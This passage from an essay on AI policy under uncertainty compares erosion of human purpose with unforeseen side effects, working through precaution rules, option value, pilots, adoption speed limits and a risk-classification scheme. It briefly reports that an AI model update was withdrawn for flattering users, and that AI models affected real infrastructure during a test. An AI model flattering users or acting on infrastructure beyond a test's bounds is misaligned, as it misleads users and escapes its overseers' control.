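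The Rio Declaration is aimed at arguments like McGinnis's, which treat uncertain evidence as a reason to wait. The scan-reading example shows why his point about benefits is stronger. But he holds benefits and risks to different standards. Nobody knows how many lives AI will save over twenty years either, so anyone who counts hoped-for cures should also count plausible harms.

Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio version requires only that measures be *cost-effective*, meaning that they reach a chosen level of safety at the lowest cost. A *cost-benefit analysis* would also ask whether that level is worth the cost. They add that Sunstein, whom the critics often cite, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability, a position he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. That principle could cover a complete and permanent collapse of human purpose, but probably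 not the loss of half a point of life satisfaction.

American regulators have had little guidance on such cases. Farber's LawAI article *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022) examines the government's 2003 instructions for weighing the costs and benefits of new rules. Under those instructions, officials who can't estimate probabilities should present several plausible scenarios, but there is no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them afterwards.

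Farber thinks that maximin is a blunt tool when precautions are expensive or would sacrifice large benefits. He favours a rule that he calls *α-precaution*, which extends Hurwicz's mix of the best and worst outcomes to a range of probabilities. Officials work out each option's lowest and highest expected welfare, then give the lowest a weight of α and the highest a weight of 1 − α. With the chance of severe erosion between 20 and 60 per cent, the ministry's options score:

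- A: 42α + 64(1 − α) = 64 − 22α
- B: 49α + 53(1 − α) = 53 − 4α
- C: 47α + 59(1 − α) = 59 − 12α

A is best if α is below 0.5, C between 0.5 and 0.75, and B above 0.75. Farber likes the rule because politicians and the public can understand it. They have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. The ministry would struggle to apply the rule to unforeseen side effects, because nobody can name the worst case for them.

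Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, develops an alternative that takes every outcome into account. She starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If the outcomes run from u₁, the worst, to uₙ, the best, then the option's value is:

u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

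If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected welfare. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of good outcomes. Suppose severe erosion has a 40 per cent chance and the other two states have 30 per cent each. Then A is worth 20 + 0.6² × 40 + 0.3² × 30 = 37.1. The table compares the options at two probabilities of erosion, with the remainder divided equally between the other states:

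| Option | Expected welfare, 20% | Cautious value, 20% | Expected welfare, 40% | Cautious value, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **64** | **50.4** | **53** | 37.1 |
| B | 53 | 45.8 | 51 | **44.7** |
| C | 59 | 49.4 | **53** | 43.1 |

At 40 per cent, the cautious minister chooses B, as she would under maximin. At 20 per cent she chooses A, though under maximin she would still choose B. Her choice also depends on the benefits. If A were worth 180 points instead of 90 when neither harm occurs, she would choose A even at 40 per cent. The method needs a probability for each state, so the ministry can use it for the erosion of purpose after settling on a figure, but not for a harm that isn't on the list.

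Buchak also explains why a government should be more cautious than some of its citizens. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy because future people will live with the damage and nobody can ask them how much risk they would accept. The same is true of children who will grow up after AI has taken over many of the roles their parents had. But caution could also harm those children by delaying treatments that some of them will need.

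## Which harm leaves time to learn and turn back?

A cautious government can put off a decision until it knows more. Delay has a downside for patients waiting for the scan-reading software, but it keeps the choice open. *Option value* is the extra value a choice has because people can still change it after learning more. It could help the ministry compare its two harms even without agreed probabilities, because one may give more warning or be easier to undo.

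### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Engineers who leave a valley alone can still dam it if people turn out to need the dam, but they can't get a flooded valley back if people come to regret it. Leaving the valley alone therefore has a value that a simple forecast of costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

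The OECD describes this as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and people can learn more before deciding.

Suppose the ministry could hand all essay marking over to AI for good. This would gain 10 points now. Later it would gain another 30 if teachers and pupils adapted, or lose 50 if their sense of purpose eroded. Waiting gains nothing now, but the ministry can choose later. If p is the chance of erosion, the options are worth:

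- Hand over now: 10 + 30(1 − p) − 50p = 40 − 80p
- Wait and learn which case holds: 30(1 − p) = 30 − 30p
- Wait and learn nothing: 30(1 − p) − 50p = 30 − 80p, or 0 if the ministry then keeps the teachers

| Chance of erosion | Hand over now | Wait and learn | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **32** | 27 | 22 |
| 20% | **24** | **24** | 14 |
| 30% | 16 | **21** | 6 |
| 50% | 0 | **15** | 0 |
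| 60% | −8 | **12** | 0 |

If waiting reveals the answer, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of erosion is above 20 per cent. The ministry's advisers put that chance anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, so none of them has a reason to object to waiting. They need to agree only on a rough lower bound, which is much easier than agreeing on a single estimate.

They still have to agree roughly on how bad the erosion would be. The later gain of 30 makes no difference to the comparison, because the ministry gets it either way if people adapt. Waiting is better if the chance of erosion times the loss is more than the 10 points the ministry gives up now. If a minister thinks the loss is 25 points instead of 50, the chance of erosion must be above 40 per cent to justify waiting, and her advisers are divided again.

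The value of waiting is also easy to exaggerate. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that economists often confuse: the value of learning after deciding to wait, and the advantage of waiting over acting now. At a 30 per cent chance of erosion, learning raises the value of waiting from 6 to 21, so it is worth 15 points to a ministry that has already decided to wait. A ministry that hasn't decided should compare 21 with the 16 it would get by acting now, which gives waiting an advantage of only 5.

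Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing decisions like this one. Later economists found that it doesn't always hold when people choose *how much* to commit, such as how many schools to convert. Both options can also be irreversible. If the ministry pays for human markers while it waits, it can't get that money back.

### When only use reveals the harm

If the ministry would learn nothing by waiting, handing over the marking is the better choice at any chance of erosion below 50 per cent. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that this is often true of AI. A summary in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. In such cases, Gans thinks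 society should generally adopt AI faster, to get the benefits and discover the harms sooner.

He adds that the case is stronger if adoption is reversible. Suppose the ministry's contract let it take the marking back as soon as purpose began to erode, losing 10 points instead of 50. At a 30 per cent chance of erosion, handing over now would be worth 10 + 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 28 points, which is better than waiting even if waiting would reveal whether purpose would erode. Handing over remains better as long as taking the marking back loses less than about 33 points.

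Reversing a technology tends to get harder as time passes, though. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge describes what people now call *Collingridge's dilemma*: people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know which changes it needs, changing it is slow and expensive. He recalls that in the early days of motoring, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Nobody could have been expected to regulate for suburbs where people have to drive to buy bread, and once such suburbs existed, no government could simply remove the cars.

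*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the early half of the dilemma to the fact that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build other activities around it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that developers sometimes know the likely consequences early, when few others do. A ministry could therefore learn something without waiting by requiring companies to share what they know. *Artificial Canaries* recommends looking for early warning signs of AI applications that are close to deployment but have not yet affected people, which would let the ministry's signposts start earlier.

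Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply after a mistake. For essay marking, this might mean keeping enough trained markers to take over again within a term. Keeping them would cost money every year, and an official who looked only at the current year's marking would see it as waste.

### Pilots and speed limits

A small trial can provide some of the information that full deployment would, without the full commitment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares immediate deployment, a pilot and waiting. A firm that waits can see how AI improves elsewhere, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices.

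Suppose the ministry hands over marking in a tenth of its schools, for a tenth of the gains and losses, and extends the change only if people adapt. At a 30 per cent chance of erosion, this is worth 1 + 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 = 20.5 points. That is almost as much as the 21 points for waiting when waiting reveals the answer, and far more than the 6 points when it doesn't.

The calculation assumes that a tenth of the schools can show what would happen to all of them, which is doubtful when the harm is to people's sense of purpose. Colleges would go on training people to mark essays because the other schools would still employ them. Pupils in the pilot schools would have cousins and friends whose teachers still read their work. A national change could therefore do serious damage even if the pilot went well.

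*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from Adner and Levinthal (2004) that a decision made in stages isn't always a real option. A real option requires a credible right to decide later, a limit on possible losses, and a meaningful later decision. A pilot that officials intend to extend regardless of its results isn't a real option.

Another possibility is to allow adoption everywhere but limit its speed. How much this helps depends on whether people discover the harm through use or through the passage of time. Suppose a new AI system has a hidden fault, and either ten or two more hospitals adopt it each month:

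| When the fault becomes visible | Ten new hospitals a month | Two new hospitals a month |
|---|---|---|
| After 360 hospital-months of use | Month 8, with 80 hospitals using it | Month 19, with 38 hospitals using it |
| After three years, however much use | 360 hospitals using it | 72 hospitals using it |

In the top row, patients' total exposure is about 360 hospital-months at either speed, so slow adoption mainly delays discovery, as Gans would expect. In the bottom row, slow adoption cuts exposure to a fifth. A ministry that doesn't know which fault it is looking for can't know which row applies. Some faults may need both wide use and years of waiting before anyone can see them.

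*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem, assuming that people learn in both ways and can't scale the technology back down. A regulator oversees a company that may know more than the regulator does. The company either gains more than society if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator caps the company's speed at the pace it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself, and revises the cap as information arrives.

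Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than this limit over everything the company might know or want. The limit stops a company from going too fast. A company that chooses to go more slowly must see some value in holding back, and society has at least as much reason to be cautious. They also prove that if the technology can expand only in steps, the limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

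The guarantee doesn't cover all of the ministry's doubts. In the model, a technology is either good or bad, and everyone starts out agreeing on the probability that it is good. But the ministry's advisers disagree about the probability of erosion, and some people would call the same outcome a liberation. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

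In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also favour gradual adoption when society learns about the risks over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm since then and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models affected real infrastructure during a test.

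### How long does a slow loss leave?

Erosion of purpose seems to allow plenty of time to turn back, since a town loses its roles gradually. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki give a useful test of when it is too late. The paper is a *failure-mode analysis*, which traces the ways something could go wrong and the safeguards that would have to fail. They count a loss of human agency as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI doesn't meet this test, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date.

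They also separate people's current influence from their chance of keeping or regaining it. One town may have handed its planning decisions to software but still have a council that can cancel the contract and several retired planners who could train others. In another, people may still make the decisions, but the last planner is about to leave and the college planning course has closed. People in the second town have more influence today but may have less than those in the first in ten years.

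This test concerns influence. To apply it to purpose, the ministry would have to ask who could still teach a role, who would want to do it and who would rely on them. The test also has a weakness as a guide to action. Nobody can be sure that a role can be restored until somebody tries, so officials can always say that the loss isn't permanent yet. And if a role returns after thirty years, that is too late for the people who spent their working lives without it.

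Skill loss probably leaves the most time to learn and turn back. If law firms stopped training juniors in 2027, the youngest lawyers with that training could still teach others in the 2060s. Carpenters in Japan rebuild the Ise shrine about every twenty years, so people who learned the work at one rebuilding can pass it on at the next.

People can sometimes recover a skill after a gap. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials refurbishing nuclear warheads had found that nobody could still make Fogbank, one of the materials they needed. The factory had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had retired or left. Restarting production took years and tens of millions of dollars. A county that wants its choirs back probably couldn't afford such an effort.

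Standards may shift before the skills are gone. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, so a long decline looks small to everyone who lives through part of it. Loren McClenachan later measured prize catches in old photographs from Key West, Florida. The average weight of the fish fell from about 20 kilograms in 1956 to about 2 in 2007, but tourists still posed proudly beside them.

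Something similar could happen with purpose. A pupil whose essays only software has ever read may not miss having a teacher who looked forward to them. If she says school feels worthwhile, the ministry can't tell whether she has adapted well or has nothing to compare it with. People who remember when teachers read the essays could help the ministry judge, but they may remember that time as better than it was.

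The people most likely to object may lose influence at the same time, since losses in work, culture and politics can reinforce each other. This affects the calculation for essay marking, where waiting is worth 21 points if the ministry learns the truth and can still refuse, and 6 otherwise. If c is the chance that both conditions hold, waiting is worth 6 + 15c at a 30 per cent chance of erosion, and beats acting now only if c is above two thirds. A ministry with an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth and a separate 80 per cent chance of still being able to refuse has a 64 per cent chance of both, so waiting is worth 15.6 and acting now is slightly better.

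The calculation shows that a slow harm can unfold over many years but leave far fewer in which anyone is able to learn and turn back. A ministry that expects to become weaker could respond by protecting its ability to refuse, for example by signing short contracts and keeping the legal power to end them, rather than by hurrying to hand over roles.

### How quickly would a surprise appear?

Unforeseen side effects vary much more in how soon people notice them and how easily they can be reversed. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o more flattering within days of releasing it, because users noticed the change at once and the company could restore the earlier version. Persistent pollutants such as PCBs are at the other extreme. Companies began to sell these industrial chemicals around 1930 for uses such as insulating electrical equipment, and in 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen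 reported finding them in fish and eagles. Governments later banned PCBs, but they break down so slowly that they are still in the environment.

Switching off an AI system is easier than removing a chemical from the sea, but the system's effects can remain. If booking software leads nurses to stop talking to each other and patients die as a result, removing the software doesn't undo those deaths. Software can also reach far more people before anybody notices a problem. A new refrigerant spreads only as fast as factories can build refrigerators, while an AI company can send the same update to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

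The two harms compare roughly as follows:

| | Erosion of purpose | Unforeseen side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to decades | Days to decades |
| Detectability | Visible in part, with the cause in dispute | Obvious if sudden and linked to a recent change, otherwise easy to mistake for something else |
| Reversibility | Good while people can still teach and want the roles, then worse | Depends on the harm and on how deeply others rely on the system |
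| Reach | Wide, but uneven between towns and trades | As wide as the system's use by the time somebody notices |

Erosion of purpose therefore usually leaves more time than a sudden side effect, and the ministry at least knows what to look for. A slow side effect may leave no time, because the damage can be complete before anyone asks about it. The ministry can't tell in advance whether a side effect will be sudden or slow. Cancellable contracts and limits on speed help with both kinds, though they do nothing for people already harmed.

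### Sorting harms without probabilities

Some risk researchers turn such comparisons into a classification. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, describe a scheme that they helped to develop for a German government advisory council on global environmental change, and they published a later account in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). They accept multiplying probability by damage for ordinary risks that science understands well. For others they think it inadequate, because bad surprises are possible, and they add six criteria:

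- *incertitude*, or how much remains unknown,
- *ubiquity*, or how widely the damage spreads,
- *persistency*, or how long it lasts,
- *reversibility*, or whether people can restore the earlier situation,
- *delay*, or how long it takes to appear after its cause,
- *mobilisation*, or how much conflict and public protest it arouses.

In theory these could produce a huge number of combinations. Klinke and Renn pick out six classes in which at least one quality is extreme, and name them after figures from Greek mythology:

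| Class | Probability | Damage | Other decisive feature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | – | Nuclear power |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | – | Earthquakes |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | Genetic engineering |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Persistent | Long-lived pollutants |
| Cassandra | High | High | Delayed | Gradual climate change |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Arouses protest | Electromagnetic fields |

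Klinke and Renn recommend science-based management for the Damocles and Cyclops classes of risk, precaution for Pythia and Pandora, and public discussion for Cassandra and Medusa. A ministry can use the scheme without exact probabilities, but it still has to classify each probability as low, high or uncertain.

People who accept the thesis of gradual disempowerment would class the erosion of purpose as a Cassandra risk, one with high probability and high damage but a long delay before the harm appears. Klinke and Renn note that the delay gives a false impression of safety, and that people may use the hope of a later remedy as an excuse to do nothing. But the ministry's advisers can't agree on whether the erosion of purpose has a high probability and would do high damage.

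Their disagreement suggests Pythia, the class named after the oracle whose prophecies were always ambiguous. Anyone who expects lost roles never to return would choose Pandora. A sceptic could choose Medusa, since the public seems to give this harm more weight than the Delphi experts did. Klinke and Renn advise answering a Medusa risk with good arguments, further research and public communication. This advice assumes that the experts are right about the danger, which is a weaker assumption here because experts on AI have no special authority on what makes a life worthwhile.

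The choice of class therefore repeats the original dispute. Still, believers who choose Cassandra and sceptics who choose Medusa would both arrive at public discussion, even if each side expected to win it. Those who choose Pythia or Pandora would arrive at precautionary limits. A harm can also belong to two classes. Klinke and Renn put gradual climate change under Cassandra and sudden, self-reinforcing warming under Pythia. The ministry could similarly separate a steady decline in choirs from a sudden wave of closures once too few singers are left.

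Unforeseen side effects fit the scheme less well. Klinke and Renn associate Pandora risks with ignorance, which seems to suit them, but a Pandora risk must also be persistent, and nobody can say how long a harm will last before anyone has described it. Even the examples of Pythia risks include chemicals whose effects people already suspect.

The ministry could get around this by classifying the technology instead of the harm. An engineer in 1930 knew that CFCs were very stable, so he could have worked out that any harm they did would be hard to stop once large amounts had escaped, even though he couldn't have predicted what they would do to the ozone layer. For AI, the ministry could ask how many people will use a system, how many other services will depend on it, and how long it would take to remove. Software on two wards that staff can switch off tomorrow would score low on all three. A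 single model that runs a country's payments, benefits and hospital records would score high, whatever its unknown faults.

A high score isn't evidence that anything will go wrong. Glass is extremely durable and almost everywhere, yet few people wish earlier generations had restricted it. Things with low scores can still do harm. DES, for example, did its damage without building up in the environment the way CFCs did.
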